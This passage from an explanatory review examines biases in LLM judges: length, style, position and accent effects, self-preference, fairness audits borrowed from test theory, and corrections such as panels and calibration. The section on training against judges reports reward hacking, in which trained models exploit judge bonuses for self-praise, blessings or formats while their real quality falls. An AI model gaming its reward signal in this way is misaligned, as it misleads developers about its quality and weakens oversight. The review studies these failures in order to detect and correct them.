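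The cheaper judges often chose the wrong answers. On average, the five answers Llama-3.1-8B rated highest included half of the five correct ones. The share was 56% for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for DeepSeek-chat. When Xu and colleagues adjusted for the added clauses, the shares rose to 82%, 76% and 100% respectively, which means these clauses caused much of the error. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five correct answers without adjustment, but on only one to three sets each.

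GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, but Xu and colleagues found that obvious filler counted against an answer, so length alone did not explain the judges' preferences.

Other tests of length give very different results, even for the same judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, and the highest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. One likely reason is that real answers differ in quality as well as length, so a slight preference for length decides fewer comparisons.

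The direction of the bias also varies between models. When one answer in a pair had been expanded, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges preferred the longer answer (0.24 to 0.44), Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, all five judges correctly preferred the longer answer in 88% to 100% of cases.

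The medical questions provide weaker evidence about length, since nobody changed the answers. In the data of Ansari and colleagues, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, even after they accounted for which model wrote each answer, but the longer answers may have been more complete. In news summaries that Xu and colleagues examined, people also scored longer summaries higher, and adjusting for length made it harder to pick the best ones.

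### Audio models that judge speech

Developers of voice assistants and speech generators now use audio language models to rate how natural or clear a synthetic voice sounds or to compare two spoken replies. Accent could affect these ratings directly. If an audio judge rated an Indian English voice as less natural than an equally good American one, a developer might reject the better system or train a new one to sound American.

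No published experiment appears to have measured how an audio judge's ratings change when a voice system's accent changes but the quality of its speech stays the same. The existing evidence is about other properties of speech.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six audio judges, including two Gemini models, on pairs of recordings. They made recordings louder, had the same voice express the same meaning in richer language, or used recordings of the same sentence in different emotional tones. Fifteen people also judged a small sample of the pairs. In this table, 0.5 means no preference.

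| Comparison | Average preference of five pairwise judges | Average preference of people |
|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels, against the original | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Richer wording, against concise wording | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Happy voice, against a neutral voice | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Sad voice, against a neutral voice | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The judges preferred louder speech about as much as human listeners did. Huo and colleagues still count this as a fault, because turning up the volume does not improve a speech system. The judges preferred richer wording much more strongly than people did. Recording length did not explain this preference, since adding silence or repeating the words did not help the concise version. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the property that had changed the verdict.

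*ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) found that the accuracy of SpeechJudge, a model trained to rate how natural speech sounds, differed by an average of 29 percentage points depending on whether the correct recording came first or second.

Some audio models may hardly use the sound. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which several models kept much of their score on a test after researchers removed the audio. If a judge doesn't use the recording, it cannot penalise an accent, but it also isn't judging the voice.

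Indirect evidence suggests that a speaker's accent may affect a judge's ratings. In *VIBE*, the speaker's accent changed how audio models answered requests. The models most affected in one set of recordings tended to be the most affected in another, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, however, a judge picked the best and worst replies that models had given to speakers with six accents, and the results for no accent differed significantly from those for mainstream American English. Because that judge rated replies to accented users, the result doesn't show how a judge would rate an accented voice.

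Human ratings of synthetic speech may not be a neutral standard either. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners' accents did not significantly affect how natural they found human speech, but when the comparison included synthetic speech, they rated voices with their own accent as more natural. Most of the listeners were in the United States, and the researchers suspect that the speech generators, trained mainly on American English, actually produced better American voices.

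### When a preference changes the ranking

A judge can be sensitive to form and still rank models correctly. If one model deserves to win 60% of comparisons and the judge reverses 12% of its verdicts at random, the model will win

$$0.60 \times 0.88 + 0.40 \times 0.12 = 57.6\%$$

of them. Its lead shrinks, but it still comes first if there are enough comparisons. The order is at risk when the errors favour one model, for example because it writes longer answers or shares a family with the judge. More comparisons do not help then, as Xu and colleagues confirmed with the elaborated answers.

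A judge can have a bias that barely affects how it ranks systems. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every judge preferred the longer of two spoken replies that people had rated as equal. Yet GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of systems still correlated with the reference ranking at more than 0.9. Only about 20% of the pairs were ties, and the preference for length didn't favour any particular system.

For the medical answers, the choice of judge changes the winner. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers an average rank of 1.44. That put it first in its own ranking, because the ranks of any two answers to a question add up to at least 3, so no other model could have averaged better than 1.56. The eight judges together put Claude Opus 5 first, with an average rank of 1.89 against Terra's 3.37.

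Without the doctors' ratings, we can't tell which choice would be better for patients. We also don't know how often published rankings have the wrong winner for such reasons. To find out, researchers would need independent ratings of the answers used in those rankings, and a measure of how much the competing models' answers differ in length, language and style. The experiments that control content most tightly give the clearest evidence that form affects a judge, but they remove the differences in quality that may outweigh the effect of form in practice.

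## Applying test-fairness methods to LLM judges

A developer who uses a judge on real answers needs to know whether it gives the same score to equally good answers from two model families. Experiments with rewritten answers can't fully settle this, because real answers differ in both form and quality. Test researchers have the same problem with accents. Duolingo's researchers used a regression to check a pronunciation scorer for differential feature functioning (DFF). The same regression works for a judge, with the judge's score in place of the pronunciation score.

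### Five steps of an audit

The auditor first states the construct, the quality the judge should measure, and checks that the judge's prompt matches it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that failed at this step. The study was meant to measure how often AI agents asserted falsehoods, but its judge flagged any incompatible statement, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. The size of this error varied between experimental conditions, so it biased the comparison. Three capable judges made the same error when scored in the same way, so a better judge would not have helped.

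The second step is to name the groups before looking at the scores. Someone who tests 20 unrelated groupings at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding a "significant" gap even if the judge is fair. The groups may be model families, languages, or the judge's own answers and everyone else's. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) adds a less obvious pairing of models that write one word at a time with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds.

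The auditor next chooses a matching criterion, which must be a measure of quality that the judge did not influence. The auditor can use unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right output) for programming, and checked answers for mathematics. Where neither exists, the auditor can create pairs in which the better answer is known, as KC did by damaging good answers. Human ratings are the fallback, and the raters must not know the judge's scores.

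The auditor then fits the regression. The group coefficient, $b_1$, is the average gap in the judge's scores between groups for answers of equal measured quality. Answers to the same question tend to be good or bad together, so the auditor should estimate the margin of error by resampling whole questions rather than single answers.

Finally, the auditor repeats the analysis on new tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched 52%. The 80% figure was very uncertain because it came from only 15 cases, and the researchers had chosen the prompt because it did well on those cases.

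### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a judge from model family A scores programs on a scale of 1 to 10. Families A and B each supply 500 programs, and unit-test results are the matching criterion. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Unit tests | Share of A's programs | Share of B's programs | Judge's average for A | Judge's average for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60% | 40% | 8.4 | 8.2 | +0.2 |
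| Failed | 40% | 60% | 5.6 | 5.0 | +0.6 |

Overall, A averages 7.28 and B averages 6.28. In the regression, A's higher pass rate accounts for 0.6 points of this gap, and $b_1$ is the remaining 0.4. If that remainder is bias, it could reverse the order of any two models whose fair averages differ by less than 0.4.

The single coefficient doesn't show that the gap is three times as large among failed programs as among working ones. The judge may overlook mistakes in its own family's code. But A's failed programs may also be closer to working, for example if they fail one test where B's fail ten. Matching programs on the share of tests passed would help to check this. The 0.2-point gap among working programs could be fair if the rubric also rewards readable code, which unit tests don't measure.

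Now suppose there are no unit tests, so the auditor matches answers on human ratings. Family A's answers really are better by 0.5 standard deviations, the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 within each family, and the judge's score rises by 0.8 for each standard deviation of true quality. The judge has no bias. Because the ratings are noisy, the regression still reports a gap in favour of A, by the same mechanism that made an ETS speech scorer seem to favour German speakers:

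$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.6) \times 0.5 = 0.16$$

Testing companies usually investigate gaps above 0.1, so this judge would fail an audit it should pass. A second independent rating of every answer would raise the reliability to 0.75 and cut the false gap to 0.10.

Comparing averages can produce the opposite error. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with an exact human standard, a model family one standard deviation above average on that standard will be only 0.7 standard deviations above average on the judge's scores. The judge seems to underrate the family by 0.3, although its errors are random. If the human scores are noisy too, the false gap shrinks, and it disappears when they also correlate at 0.7 with the exact standard.

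### The regression applied to real judges

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression of this kind to measure self-preference. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers. Three trained people rated each answer too, and the average of their ratings was the matching criterion. The regression was

$$J = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j H + \gamma_j\,\text{Own} + \lambda_{F}\,\text{Family} + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

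Here $J$ is the score from judge $j$ and $H$ is the average human rating. $\text{Own}$ is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and $\text{Family}$ is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. The term $\delta_j$ accounts for some judges giving higher scores to every model, and $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between the six qualities rated, such as completeness and faithfulness.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference.

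Noise in the human ratings could explain some of this. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, averaged 0.28. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.54, so nearly half the variance in the matching criterion was noise. That much noise would make a judge whose own answers are better than average seem to favour itself. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the two weakest models' answers, the estimates fell slightly, as they would if noise were part of the cause.

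Two other results suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. The estimates stayed similar when the average score from judges in another model family replaced the human ratings. Llama 3 8B underrated itself most on faithfulness, where human raters saw hardly any difference between the models, so noisy matching could not have created a large gap.

Raw comparisons of newer judges are harder to interpret. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own output 0.86 points higher than other models' output, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison. Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. An auditor should check for this clustering first, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same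 score will show almost no gap between any two groups.

Human ratings are expensive, so *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* builds the matching criterion from the other judges' scores. This can reveal a judge that differs from the others, but it can't detect a preference that all the judges share, because that preference becomes part of the criterion.

### Critiques from measurement theory

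Where the audit uses human ratings, it depends on the assumption that they measure the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption. Researchers have mostly defended LLM judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human scores. This correlation, which measurement theorists call convergent validity, is good evidence only if the human scores are themselves valid.

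Their example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to test LLM judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition that covered grammar and good writing in individual sentences. Later researchers had LLM judges choose between two summaries or score one at a time, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. Some prompts changed the definition of fluency and others left it out. A correlation between such scores and the original ratings doesn't show that both measure fluency. Judges also tend to confuse qualities, so a summary's fluency can affect its relevance score.

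Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted LLM judges too quickly. Their position paper draws on a selection of well-known work, so it shows that LLM judges have problems but not how often those problems change a result.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the relevant meaning and change it when an edit alters that meaning. Across seven judges and four subject areas, stability under the first kind of edit was 0.945, but responsiveness to the second was only 0.319. The judges usually noticed when an edit made a claim cover more cases but often missed when it made the claim more definite. Experiments with typing errors, such as the one by Ryu and colleagues, measure only stability, which a judge could achieve perfectly by giving every answer 7 out of 10.

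*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a similar split. It includes comparisons between cloned answers, which give a judge no reason to prefer either. In a study of 102 items, the judging set-up passed every clone test but failed both strict tests of whether its verdicts were useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore reports four properties separately: accuracy, resistance to bias, independence of errors between judges, and whether others can check how the judge reached its verdicts. *LLJ Cards* (2026) turns the same concerns into questions that researchers answer when they document their use of a judge.

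Researchers disagree about how much the statistics of testing can help. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, argue for many-facet Rasch measurement, which testing organisations use to separate a rater's severity from a speaker's ability. They applied it to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The models ranked the comments much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, a higher answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment. The models still agreed closely about violence, with an alpha of 0.758, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem with that scale.

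*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a low value of KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, does not necessarily mean that an LLM judge is inaccurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers for ten specific points each. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for an error-free set of verdicts on the same answers.

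The coefficient was low because the answers were similar in quality. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, so it falls when those differences are small, however good the judge is. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied. Yet one published paper had treated a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model could not serve as a judge.

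The judge's error rates were far more informative. It wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing points and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was too lenient. Measuring these rates requires correct labels. The experiment used one judge and only 13 questions, but the main argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on the judge tested.

Zhu objects only to interpreting the statistics as properties of the judge. Rasch models avoid part of this problem because they include several raters, with a separate term for rater severity.

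### Where judges differ from speaking tests

Much of what test researchers learned about speech scorers also applies to LLM judges. A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still be heavily biased against a small group, and a judge trained on biased ratings can learn the bias. A model can also detect a feature that doesn't affect its scores. For example, a judge may recognise its own model family's style without rewarding it, so researchers have to change the style and see whether the scores change. *Beyond the Surface* found that giving different models' answers a uniform style reduced self-preference, which suggests that style affects scores.

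Style is harder to classify than accent, however. Test developers can ask listeners whether an accent makes speech harder to understand, but whether formatting improves an answer depends on where people will read it. *Judging the Judges* measured style bias of between 0.10 and 0.76 in five judges, mostly in favour of answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, over plain prose. A good judge should perhaps reward a list of instructions in a chat window, where it may be easier to follow, but in a text message the same formatting symbols are clutter.

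Bias in speech scoring and bias in LLM judges also harm different people. A candidate who loses points for an accent may lose a university place and can't easily change how they speak. A developer whose model loses points for its formatting can change it quickly. The people most affected by a biased judge are often users who choose a worse model because of its ranking.

Statistical evidence about LLM judges is also scarcer than the number of answers suggests. A testing company can compare hundreds of speakers of each language, while Spiliopoulou and colleagues had 5,364 answers but only nine models, two or three per family. That is enough to measure how a judge treats those models, but it is weak evidence about how the judge would treat a new model from the same family.

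The models are also not independent of one another or of the judge, because developers often train a new model on text from an older one. Chehbouni and colleagues describe work on "preference leakage", in which a judge favours models trained on data from a model related to it, and the effect grows with the similarity. An auditor who groups models by company would miss this if a company had trained its model on a competitor's output.

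### Training a model against its judge

Candidates can adapt to an automated scorer too, for example by memorising a long passage. But most people take a test only a few times and learn little about why they received their score. When a judge supplies the reward in training, the model being trained produces many answers, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well, and it can repeat this for hundreds of steps.

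In a simple model, the judge's score is true quality plus a bias, and training on that score raises whichever part is easier to raise. Researchers call it reward hacking when the bias keeps growing while true quality stays level or falls.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with biases they added themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on either instruction-following tasks or medical questions, using scores from a larger Qwen model. In each training run, answers got a bonus of 0.5 for one feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, and its score without the bonus then stalled or fell. The table gives results on separate tests of the same skills.

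| Training | Instruction following (IFBench) | Medical questions (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |

In four of the six runs, the model ended up worse than before training, and in a fifth it was barely better. One general test that uses an LLM evaluator hardly showed some of the damage. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator also gave higher scores for the same tricks.

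The model exploited some biases much sooner than others. It began to exploit the bonus for blessings at about step 68, but took more than 450 steps to exploit the one for self-praise. The biases it exploited early rewarded features that were already about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad answers. This pattern comes from only six runs. If it holds more widely, models are likely to learn early to exploit a bias towards something that often accompanies quality, such as length, and that bias will be hard to notice.

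These bonuses were large and deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show that a slight natural preference would do as much harm. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used judges with only their natural errors. The judge marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the weighted share it marked as met became the reward. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. Three newer models from different companies checked both judges' decisions.

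With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply but the checkers' scores soon levelled off. Early in training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the medical criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

The results of a check before training would have been much less alarming. GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria on answers from the untrained model. That figure has a different denominator, but the answers also came from a model that had not yet adapted to the judge. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, support the checkers' view. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

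A stronger judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when a model was trained with a stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the untrained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A speech scorer that does not assess content has the same weakness as an incomplete rubric.

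An audit on a fixed set of answers is therefore not enough for a judge used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades new answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another family. Since the stronger judge also makes mistakes, the size of the gap between their scores means little, but a gap that keeps growing is a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how differently the model writes when its prompt includes the rubric. This measure needs no second judge, and its correlations with the checkers' scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97.

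### How well corrections work

The simplest correction is to show each pair of answers in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes any average advantage for the first position but requires twice as many judgments. Some newer judges may hardly need it. KC cites earlier work in which the order shifted win rates by up to 25 percentage points, whereas *Judging the Judges* found a position bias of at most 0.04. But a small average bias does not guarantee consistent verdicts. KC's small judge had a position bias of only 0.08 in Swahili, yet it gave different verdicts in the two orders for about half the pairs. Averaging turns many such pairs into ties, which avoids overstating the judge's preference but leaves less information. Averaging also has no effect on a preference for features of the answer itself, such as length or style.

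Length control subtracts the part of a score that length predicts. The experiments with empty clauses showed that this helps when someone has added words without adding content. In ordinary use, though, longer answers are often better. The judges that Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested gave longer answers higher scores, but the link practically disappeared once the regression included human ratings. Subtracting the effect of length from those scores would have removed something that people also valued.

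Penalizing long answers during training can make a model worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with such a penalty. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A multiple-choice test showed no loss, so a developer who relied on it would have considered the correction a success.

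The right strength of correction is also hard to find. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) calls one length bias "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". Training made answers 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with full correction. In one of these runs, the model's test score fell from 21.2 before training to 16.2 at the end.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to tell which it had done. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or to select its best answers, then measuring what else has changed, at least in length, confidence and flattery.

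Panels of judges should help if the judges make different mistakes. Of the 33 multilingual papers surveyed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, only one used a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel adds. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the majority view of 100 people was the standard. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

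$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6.

| Test set | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
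| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

On MNLI, the combined vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. Even when all nine actual judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the actual panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

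The comparison with the best judge is somewhat harsh, because a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. The test sets also included many items on which people disagree, although a test with pairs of chatbot answers gave a similar result, 2.0 effective votes. A mixed panel can dilute one judge's preference for answers from its own model family, but it cannot remove a preference that most of its members share, just as adding examiners cannot remove an accent penalty that they all apply.

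The correction that addresses shared preferences most directly is to calibrate the judge on a sample with human scores. The judge scores all of a model's answers, people score a random sample, and the average difference in the sample corrects the overall average:

$$\hat\mu = \bar J_{\text{all}} - (\bar J_{\text{sample}} - \bar H_{\text{sample}})$$

In a hypothetical example, a judge gives a model's 10,000 answers an average score of 8.1. On a random 200 of those answers, the judge averages 8.0 and people average 7.5. Subtracting the 0.5 difference from 8.1 gives a corrected average of 7.6. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend separate corrections for each quality being scored and for models inside and outside the judge's family, because the bias can differ across qualities and between the two groups of models.

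Calibration reduces the number of human scores needed, but the saving is limited. With unlimited judge scores and the best possible weighting, the number needed falls to about $1 - r^2$ of the original, where $r$ is the correlation between judge and human scores. That is 51% when $r$ is 0.7 and 19% when it is 0.9. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that the saving cannot exceed half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit often applies to developers of the strongest models, because no stronger judge exists.

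A calibrated judge also inherits any biases the human raters have. The correction applies only to answers like those in the sample, so a developer who trains a model against the judge needs new human scores for the trained model's answers.
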